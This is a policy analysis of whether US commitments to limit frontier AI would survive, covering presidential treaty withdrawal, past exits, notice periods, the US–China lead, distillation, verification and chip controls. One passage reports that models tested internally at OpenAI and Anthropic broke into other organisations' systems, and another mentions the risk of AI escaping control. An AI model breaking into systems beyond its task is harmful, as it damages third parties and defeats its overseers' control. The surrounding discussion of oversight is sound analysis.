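A president can withdraw the United States from almost any international agreement without asking Congress, so the next president could undo a promise to limit AI. Still, the country has stayed in most of its major arms and environmental treaties for decades. It has also broken some of its obligations without withdrawing.

### Who may end an agreement

Under international law, a head of state can withdraw their country from a treaty by giving notice if the treaty allows it. American law is less settled, because the Constitution covers how to make treaties but not how to end them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how practice has changed. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law, and for most of the next century presidents acted with the approval of Congress or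 the Senate. In 1899 William McKinley's administration cancelled parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own, and during the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to act alone.

The Supreme Court has considered once whether a president can end a treaty without Congress, and it did not answer the question. When Jimmy Carter decided to end the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial court ruled against Carter and an appeals court ruled for him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Four justices thought this was a political question for the president and Congress to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early because Congress had taken no formal step to oppose Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had to decide.

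According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the mainstream legal view is that a president may unilaterally withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute restricts it. It is unclear whether such a restriction would be upheld.

In 2019 Congress set a mild limit on withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The government had to give Congress 120 days' notice before telling other countries that it was leaving. Trump notified those countries in May 2020 without waiting. That September the Justice Department's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because carrying out treaties and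 conducting diplomacy belong to the president alone. Earlier administrations had claimed only that presidents could leave treaties when Congress had not objected. The opinion does not bind courts or Congress, but the executive branch treats such opinions as binding on itself.

In 2023 Congress for the first time barred a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. Leaving NATO now requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The president may not spend money on an unapproved exit and must notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days ahead. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, had said in March that a president could not decide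 this alone. A bipartisan bill introduced in September would end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026).

A court might well enforce the NATO law. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges can decide whether a statute unconstitutionally limits the president's foreign policy powers, and a president's legal position is weakest when defying a statute. But in 2015 the Court struck down a statute that interfered with the president's power to recognise foreign governments, and government lawyers would argue that the power to leave a treaty is similar.

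A plaintiff would also need the right to sue. Courts require plaintiffs to have suffered a particular injury, and individual members of Congress have usually failed this test. An early version of the NATO law would have made the test easier to meet by letting either house authorise a lawsuit, but Congress dropped the provision.

Approval by both houses of Congress, which Hathaway prefers, makes an agreement harder to leave only if the law approving it limits withdrawal. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that Trump could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress's approval because Congress had set no such limits, according to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in ending any agreement it did much to create. That would give the other parties more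 assurance that the United States would stay, but presidents have not accepted it.

A president cannot repeal a statute by leaving a treaty. If Congress had banned large training runs to carry out an AI treaty, the ban would stay in force after the withdrawal unless Congress had made it depend on membership. But the president could decline to enforce it. In 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law against TikTok, and Apple and Google restored the app to their stores after his officials assured them that they would face no penalties. An AI company might accept a similar assurance, though the next president might not honor it.

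### The agreements that the United States has left

The main exits since 2001 cover treaties, an executive agreement and a political commitment.

| Agreement | Kind | Notice and exit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | Notice December 2001, left June 2002 | It prevented defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment, with a UN resolution behind it | No notice period, left May 2018 | Its limits would expire, and it did not cover missiles |
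| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | Notice February 2019, left August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | Notice May 2020, left November 2020 | Russian violations |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | Notice November 2019, left November 2020 | Unfair costs to Americans while China's emissions could grow |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | Notice January 2025, left January 2026 | It did not reflect American values and cost taxpayers money |
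| UN climate convention | Article II treaty | Notice February 2026, exit due February 2027 | Contrary to American interests |

Cheating was the main reason for only two of the withdrawals, from the INF and Open Skies treaties. George W. Bush withdrew the US from the ABM Treaty because he thought the threat had changed since 1972 and wanted to build missile defenses the treaty banned. A president could leave an AI agreement because a rival had cheated, a country outside the agreement was catching up, or the technology had changed so much that the limits no longer made sense.

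When Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Compliance by the other side therefore does not guarantee that the United States will stay in an agreement. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

The legal status of the Iran nuclear deal is still disputed. The Obama administration called it a set of political commitments, while a speaker at an event described in Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties* called it a sole executive agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) says that a Security Council resolution made at least some of the deal's provisions binding under international law. The United States could therefore leave easily under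 American law, but it may have broken an international obligation by doing so.

The Paris Agreement shows how quickly the United States can reverse an international commitment. Barack Obama joined in 2016, Donald Trump withdrew in 2020, and Joe Biden signed the documents to rejoin on his first day in office. The return took effect on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Each new president could act alone because Congress had never voted on the agreement.

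The broadest exit order came on 7 January 2026, when Trump told his government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected to the UN. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives a single reason for leaving all of them, which is that membership was "contrary to the interests of the United States". It adds that the president was still reviewing other findings.

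Most of the 66 bodies, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the UN University, conduct research, hold discussions or provide funding, and do not limit what governments may do. Two have more bearing on AI: the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report weapons transfers, and the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved without opposition in 1992. The order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed, so it was unclear whether the United States would formally leave the climate convention. It gave formal notice on 27 February, as recorded in the United Nations' official notification to other members, *United States of America* (2026).

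The exits look less typical beside the treaties that the country kept. Take 16 well-known treaties on weapons and the environment that the Senate approved and that took effect after 1922:

- The United States still belongs to seven: the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections, the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment.
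- Four expired or gave way to a successor while it was a member: the Washington Naval Treaty, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START.
- It has left three, the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and is leaving the UN climate convention.
- It suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023, after Russia had left.

These are famous treaties and not a random sample, but they are the kind an AI agreement would most resemble. The United States stayed a long time even in the ones it left: 30 years in the ABM Treaty, 31 in the INF Treaty and almost 19 in Open Skies. By contrast, its two memberships of the Paris Agreement lasted four years and just under five, and it kept to the Iran deal for less than three.

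### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tested this difference on a much larger set of 7,966 international agreements. The United States signed them between 1982 and 2012, and all were listed in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's register. About 5% were Article II treaties and the rest were executive agreements. Nyarko counted an agreement as over when it disappeared from the register. By that measure, 20% ended, after an average of 7.3 years.

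Nyarko used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates the chance of an agreement ending in each year, given that it has lasted until then. A simple comparison of lifespans would mislead, because most of the agreements were still in force when the data ended. The models also control for the president who signed each agreement, the partner country, the subject, and how much support the president had in the Senate.

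Treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements in every version of the analysis. A typical agreement had an estimated 15% chance of ending during the study period if it was a treaty and 50% if it was an executive agreement. The register does not separate sole executive agreements, which presidents make alone, from those that Congress authorised. To test whether sole executive agreements explained the gap, Nyarko removed the shortest-lived tenth of agreements, on the pessimistic assumption that these were the ones presidents had made alone, and the gap remained.

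Nyarko thinks treaties last longer because they are harder to approve. A president who expects to abandon an agreement will not spend months looking for 67 Senate votes, so the other country can take the use of a treaty as a sign that the president intends to keep the agreement. If this is right, the gap in durability should be larger when the president has less support in the Senate. It was slightly larger, but Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because no president in the period studied could pass a treaty without the other party's help.

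This explanation is one of selection. Presidents may use treaties for promises they already intend to keep, and the Senate may approve only those with lasting support. In that case, the treaty procedure picks out agreements that were already likely to last, rather than making them last longer. If a president disliked an AI agreement but sent it to the Senate under pressure, the vote would do little to make it last.

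Selection also occurs by subject matter. Treaties made up 94% of extradition agreements, which countries expect to keep indefinitely, but only 1% of defence agreements, many of which cover a particular project or exercise. Nyarko sorted agreements into 38 subjects to account for this, but a military alliance and a short equipment loan could both count as defence. The register also does not show why an agreement ended. Some expired on schedule, some were replaced by newer ones, and some ended because the other country left.

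The study is therefore good evidence that agreements made as treaties last longer, but weaker evidence that turning a particular agreement into a treaty would make it last longer. It conflicts only partly with Hathaway's argument, because agreements that Congress approves after seeing the finished text are rare, and almost all the executive agreements in Nyarko's data were of other kinds.

### Breaking obligations while staying in

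A country can also miss a treaty obligation and remain a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to destroy its stockpile of about 28,000 tonnes by April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012. The United States got the extension and finished in July 2023, more than 11 years after the extended deadline.

The US government wanted to destroy its chemical weapons and spent tens of billions of dollars doing so. But people who lived near depots in Colorado and Kentucky opposed burning the weapons, Congress made the army look for other methods, and the new plants took years to build. Inspectors could see the remaining weapons throughout, so other members responded with extra reporting requirements but no penalties. An equally long delay in registering AI chips would be more serious, because the owners could keep using them in the meantime.

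*Medellín v. Texas* shows how a single US state can put the country in breach of international law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American officials had violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans facing death sentences that they had a right to contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review the cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, whom it had convicted of murder. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the international judgment was not enforceable in American courts unless Congress passed a law to make it enforceable, and that the president could not do so alone.

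In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas courts did not have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice unless Congress passed a law requiring it. Congress did not pass one, and Texas executed José Medellín that August. The United States had withdrawn in 2005 from the protocol that allowed the international court to hear disputes over consular rights, such as his. The operator of a data centre near Dallas could likewise ignore an inspection order under an AI agreement unless an American statute required compliance.

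The United States has disabled enforcement at the World Trade Organization (WTO) while remaining a member. Countries that lose a trade case can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose judges need the approval of every member. The Trump administration blocked all new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. A losing country can now leave a case unresolved indefinitely by appealing, as the United States did in January 2023 after WTO panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

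American officials of both parties argue that judges on the WTO's Appellate Body invented obligations that members never agreed to and missed their deadlines. Many other governments accept that the system needs reform but say that one member should not stop it from working in the meantime. The rules allowed the United States to block each appointment because appointments require consensus. Under the Scher draft, Washington or Beijing could use its veto over inspections in the same way.

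The United States did not submit its required report on greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, while it was still a member of the climate convention. Its formal exit may therefore change little in practice, according to Just Security.

### A five-year agreement with four months' notice

Most proposals for AI limits cover the restrictions in much more detail than how they would end. Finke studied the exit terms of earlier weapons and environmental agreements and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. The exit terms mainly deal with individual countries that want to leave early.

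Finke proposes a five-year agreement to cap computing power. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

Any party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Arms treaties often have such a clause, which typically lets a country withdraw if it decides that events have "jeopardized" its "supreme interests". The country must give its reasons, but the other parties cannot overrule its decision.

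The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when construction started would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short by past standards. Of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites, about 28% had shorter notice periods.

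Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because countries have used such clauses controversially. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members do not recognise its exit. Without a clause, a country could still try to withdraw under the Vienna Convention's rule on unforeseen fundamental changes. Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members might qualify.

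The scenario fits an outsider better than the United States or China. A member that leaves already has data centres, so it does not need four months to build one. It could prepare its code and data during the notice period and start training the day after the period ends. Finke assumes the United States leads by about seven months, so if both countries restarted together, China would still be behind. China would therefore have good reason to want a longer notice period than the United States would. The Scher draft requires a year's notice.

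A fixed term has problems too. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the final year preparing for a race. Five years is also longer than a presidential term, so the president who signed the agreement might not be in office when it came up for renewal.

### Easy exit and credible promises

The argument for an easy exit is that governments will accept stricter limits if they can leave a bad agreement. Most treaties allow withdrawal. Nyarko cites a study that found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a random sample of UN treaties. But the right to leave does not always win votes, as Clinton found when he sought Senate approval for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Senators who doubted that cheating could be detected had no reason to think they would know when to leave.

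The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years with a six-month notice period, which partly answers critics of easy exit who object that nobody gives up much for a promise that may last four months. Each side had a reason to stay because it expected the other to respond if it left. The day after the United States left in 2002, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, although that treaty had never taken effect. Missile defences also took many years to build, so an exit did not leave Russia suddenly exposed. Training a model takes months at most, so an AI agreement would have to rely more on its notice period to protect the other parties from sudden exposure.

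An AI agreement can still have value if countries have the right to leave, but that right becomes dangerous if one country can gain a decisive lead before the others can respond. Physical restrictions would reduce this danger more than legal ones. The other countries would have more time to respond if each government had to disable its large computing clusters before leaving, as in the Scher draft, or if restarting them required keys held by several countries. Finke does not assume that such controls will exist.

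Congress could still make an American promise stronger with a single law that approves an AI agreement, bans large training runs and forbids withdrawal without congressional consent. It could also authorise either house to sue if the president withdrew anyway, and make inspection orders enforceable in American courts, which would avoid the enforcement problem in *Medellín*. By Nyarko's reasoning, a president who accepted those terms would give China better evidence of American intentions than one who merely signed the agreement.

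Rejoining would repair only part of the damage from an exit. A later president could probably return to the climate convention quickly because, according to analysis in Just Security, the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid and the convention lets a country back in after 90 days. An AI treaty could make rejoining just as easy. But if American companies had trained more powerful models while the US was out, the other members would have to decide whether to let the companies keep them, and China would probably have trained its own.

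## The argument that competition with China rules out limits

Members of the Trump administration often give China as the reason for refusing to slow frontier AI. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

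1. The United States leads China in frontier AI.
2. A limit would cost the leader more than the follower.
3. China could break the limit in secret.
4. Falling behind China would be worse than the risks of racing.
5. The United States should therefore refuse binding limits, though it may still talk.

Much of this argument has come from Trump himself. After Xi's visit in September, he said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the country must beat China and that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax" (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning the race would keep the United States the dominant power of the century (Fox Business, *China closes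 gap in AI model development*).

The claim about cheating comes mainly from think tanks. The R Street Institute points to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the world's largest biological weapons programmes. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, add that inspectors would need access to models, data and code that no country is likely to grant. They expect rivals to use any American limit to catch up or race ahead. (Thierer works at R Street, so these are not two independent opinions.)

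Trump and Sacks reach the same conclusion from opposite views of the US lead over China. Trump thinks the lead is so large that America has nothing to gain by opening up. Sacks thought it was only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown safe and getting no clear answer. If no lead would be large enough, the argument doesn't really depend on the size of the lead.

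### How far ahead the United States is

Several groups have measured the gap as the time since American models could first do what the best Chinese models do now. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and later assessed GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The most recent estimate, from late November, is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

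| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking skills of both models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware | Leading models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

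Only the top of Epoch's range reaches Trump's figure of at least a year. Still, the United States is clearly ahead, though a single release can easily hide that. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of web design code. In response, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

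By September Kimi K3 had slipped from third to ninth on one widely used index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the top Chinese model scored 47 on that index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement over how far Chinese models trail American ones. Developers can tune their models to published tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found that downloadable models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro was about two months behind. In CAISI's testing, V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest and the leading American model scored 100%, but on an unpublished programming test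 they scored 44% and 78%.

Release dates also distort comparisons of public models and make the American lead look smaller than it is. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

All the figures in the table measure China's past lag, which is different from how long it will need to catch up. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that any estimate of the time China will need to match today's best model is a forecast, which depends on its chips and talent. If chips become scarcer, a country that is seven months behind may need a year to catch up.

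Experts disagree on whether the gap between the US and China is widening. CAISI's data show that it is, while an independent index showed it roughly constant, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda. CAISI's implicit reply is that it fixed its set of tests before seeing the results.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese competitors, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. One of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is modest for building the next frontier model, but it is enough to exceed the training cap in the Scher draft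 within a few hours, so a shortage of chips would not by itself keep China to a low limit.

### Would a limit cost the leader most?

Whether a limit on frontier AI would reduce the US lead over China depends on the limit. A fixed ceiling on training would, because Chinese companies would catch up once they reached it. A rule requiring both countries to report accidents would not put either at a disadvantage.

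Limits that slowed American AI development might also slow China's, because China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American companies paid to discover. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can move fast but never overtakes the boat. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

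ChinaTalk estimates that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover roughly 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observed. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Cutting American computing power would shrink the lead, but by less than it seems, because each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last.

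The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin and rests partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran in 2025. The link may also be weakening. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. If the safeguards hold, an American slowdown would no longer slow China. But China would also start from further behind. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Either way, the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China is too strong.

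### Cheating

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a weaker precedent than R Street suggests. It violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty had no inspections, so the violation is little evidence of how a limit with inspections would fare. R Street has a stronger argument that nobody can tell a compliant AI research programme from one that breaks the rules. Earlier verification studies found that inspectors could monitor large data centres but would struggle to monitor small clusters and research.

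A secret Chinese project would have two handicaps under an agreement. It would need chips that China's companies badly want for open use, and it would have no newer American models to copy, because Americans would have stopped making them. But better software would reduce the number of chips it needed.

China has at least as much reason to worry about American cheating as the United States has to worry about Chinese cheating. American companies have far more chips to hide and already keep strong models unreleased for months. McBride and Thierer argue that nations in general cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, yet they write as if only "illiberal nations" would break a limit. If their general claim is true, it applies to Washington too, and Beijing would want the same inspections.

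### Is losing worse than racing?

Much of the argument depends on the judgement that AI itself is not very dangerous. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new threats from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The evidence since then is serious, though it concerns hacking more than weapons. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing internally had broken into other organisations' systems.

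The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that losing control of such a system would threaten both countries, so they need a shared interest rather than mutual trust. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party, which puts its own survival first, has reason to fear a rogue AI causing chaos across China. The party may fear an American model more than a Chinese one, because competitors and investors press American companies hard to release models quickly.

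This reply works only if both governments believe the danger is real. It is also strongest for accidents, because a shared fear of accidents does not prevent a deliberate attack.

Supporters of racing also tend not to mention that speeding up may keep the United States ahead but lead both countries to develop dangerous abilities sooner. If China's models match American ones about six months later, every dangerous ability that American companies develop soon reaches China, often in a model that anyone can download. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack software when the British and American testers asked.

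The argument also assumes that the AI race can be won, as Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. The Trump administration treats AI as a race with a finish, whereas the Biden administration treated it as one a country could lead but not necessarily win. A short lead at the right moment is worth almost any risk if the winner dominates the world for good, but it is only a temporary advantage if the race has no end.

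### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model can show how these claims affect one another. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to the United States, losing it is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −L. If the United States races, the chance of catastrophe is c, and if there is no catastrophe, the United States wins with probability p. Under an agreement, the chance of catastrophe is r. If there is no catastrophe, China cheats undetected with probability u, which is worth 0 to the United States, and otherwise the two countries share an outcome worth s.

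Racing is worth (1 − c)p − cL.

An agreement is worth (1 − r)(1 − u)s − rL.

With p = 0.8, s = 0.6, u = 0.2, r = 0.02 and L = 10, the agreement is worth 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2, or about 0.27, and racing is worth 0.8 − 10.8c. The agreement is better if c exceeds about 4.9%. If the chance of undetected cheating, u, rises to 0.5, the agreement's value falls to about 0.09 and the threshold rises to about 6.5%.

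| Assumption changed | Agreement is better once c exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Perfect verification (u = 0) | 3.8% |
| Even chance of undetected cheating (u = 0.5) | 6.5% |
| Certain cheating (u = 1) | 9.3% |
| Agreement is less safe (r = 0.05) | 7.8% |
| Catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good (L = 1) | 19% |

With these numbers, verification matters less than the disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would sign even if China were certain to cheat, while someone who thinks it is close to zero, as Trump's word "hoax" implies, would refuse even a perfectly verified agreement.

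That last result is absurd, and it comes from the model's worst omission, which is that more cheating would mean more danger. The model keeps the chance of catastrophe under an agreement at 2% even when China is secretly building the dangerous systems.

It also assigns losing to China a value of zero. Suppose instead that losing, whether in an open race or to secret cheating, has a value of −2. With u = 0.2, the threshold barely moves, to 5.0%, because the United States is as likely to lose by racing as by being cheated. With u = 0.5, it rises to about 12%. People who think Chinese dominance would be a disaster are therefore right to care a lot about verification, provided they think cheating is much more likely than losing an open race.

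Nobody knows the value of c, and the model also leaves out several possibilities. The United States could leave an agreement after catching China, or start with a weak limit and tighten it. A third country might catch up, and a dispute over inspections might lead to a war. The chance of winning would also change if Chinese companies could no longer copy American AI models.

### China's own refusal to slow down

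Bessent is right that China has not offered to pause. On 14 September, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to hold back China's AI. According to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026), Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy, not to hold it back.

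But China was rejecting a one-sided offer. Amodei had proposed that democracies slow down while using stricter controls on chips and distillation to keep their lead over China as large as possible. No Chinese government would welcome that, and its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally.

Other Chinese statements leave more room. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing set up, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. An updated safety framework from China's internet regulator calls for monitoring whether AI could develop beyond human control. Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for discussing rules with Washington: the two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that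 the rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires outside audits from 2028. That seems generous, since neither is a federal rule and Washington has kept its framework for testing models secret.

Each government can now cite the other's refusal. Bessent's argument would be much weaker if China offered a verified limit, but Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax would not be.

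### Chips as leverage

The United States does not have to wait for such an offer, because it controls the best AI chips, which China wants and cannot yet make in comparable numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory, an essential part of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying these figures puts Huawei's output, measured in computing power, at around 1/200 of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1/100 in 2028.

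The controls seem to be having an effect. In the autumn of 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and the developer of GLM reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies and has an interest in strict rules, says they remain close behind because of talent, loopholes and distillation.

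Washington could offer to relax some chip controls if China accepted inspections, or threaten to tighten them if it refused. But most people who support the controls want them to keep the US ahead. A control that the government will never relax holds China back but cannot win concessions from it. Selling the chips without asking for anything in return would also waste the leverage. The Council estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

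### The security agencies and the dispute with Anthropic

Even if China accepted limits, parts of the American government would want to keep their freedom to act. Werbach points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws, persuading people to become informants and disrupting an enemy's AI, also help soldiers and spies. He doubts that either country will give up these uses.

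The National Security Agency, which attacks and defends computer networks, will insist on a major role in deciding when companies may release frontier models, according to Asia Society. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release so that it can test the model's hacking abilities. The thresholds are secret because they might reveal what American agencies can do, and shared testing with China would carry the same risk.

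The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly the military resists outside conditions. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

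According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The White House also forced out Collin Burns in April, after four days as head of CAISI, the government's testing centre, because he had worked at Anthropic.

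The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military uses AI and who decides that, while most proposed limits concern how companies train it. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI leaves the Pentagon free to interpret its terms, but Anthropic's conditions would not have.

A verified limit would give the Pentagon much less freedom. If the government regards an American supplier's influence over its models as a security risk, it is unlikely to accept a remote off switch that China would help control, which the Scher draft allows for. Exempting military AI might win over the Pentagon, much as the promise of underground tests won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963, but it would create the same loophole as any other national security exclusion.

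## What AI companies and their investors want

In late 2026 the heads of the leading American developers were calling for more restraint than their government was. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, and both supported slowing development if their rivals did too. But none of the big companies had campaigned for a treaty that would cap training.

### Where seven companies stand

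| Company | Common standards | Slower development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory testing and a government that can block a model | Wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI |
| OpenAI | Wants mandatory federal testing, without a power to block | Its chief executive supports "pacing" |
| Google | Signed the White House Accord | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Anthropic's call |
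| SpaceXAI | Signed the White House Accord | Elon Musk backed Anthropic's call in three words |
| Meta | Signed the White House Accord, after refusing the EU's voluntary code in 2025 | Its chief scientist signed a statement by AI employees |
| Nvidia | Signed the White House Accord | – |
| Microsoft | Attended the signing but did not sign | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the six companies that signed the accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page document asks each company for four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its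 terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

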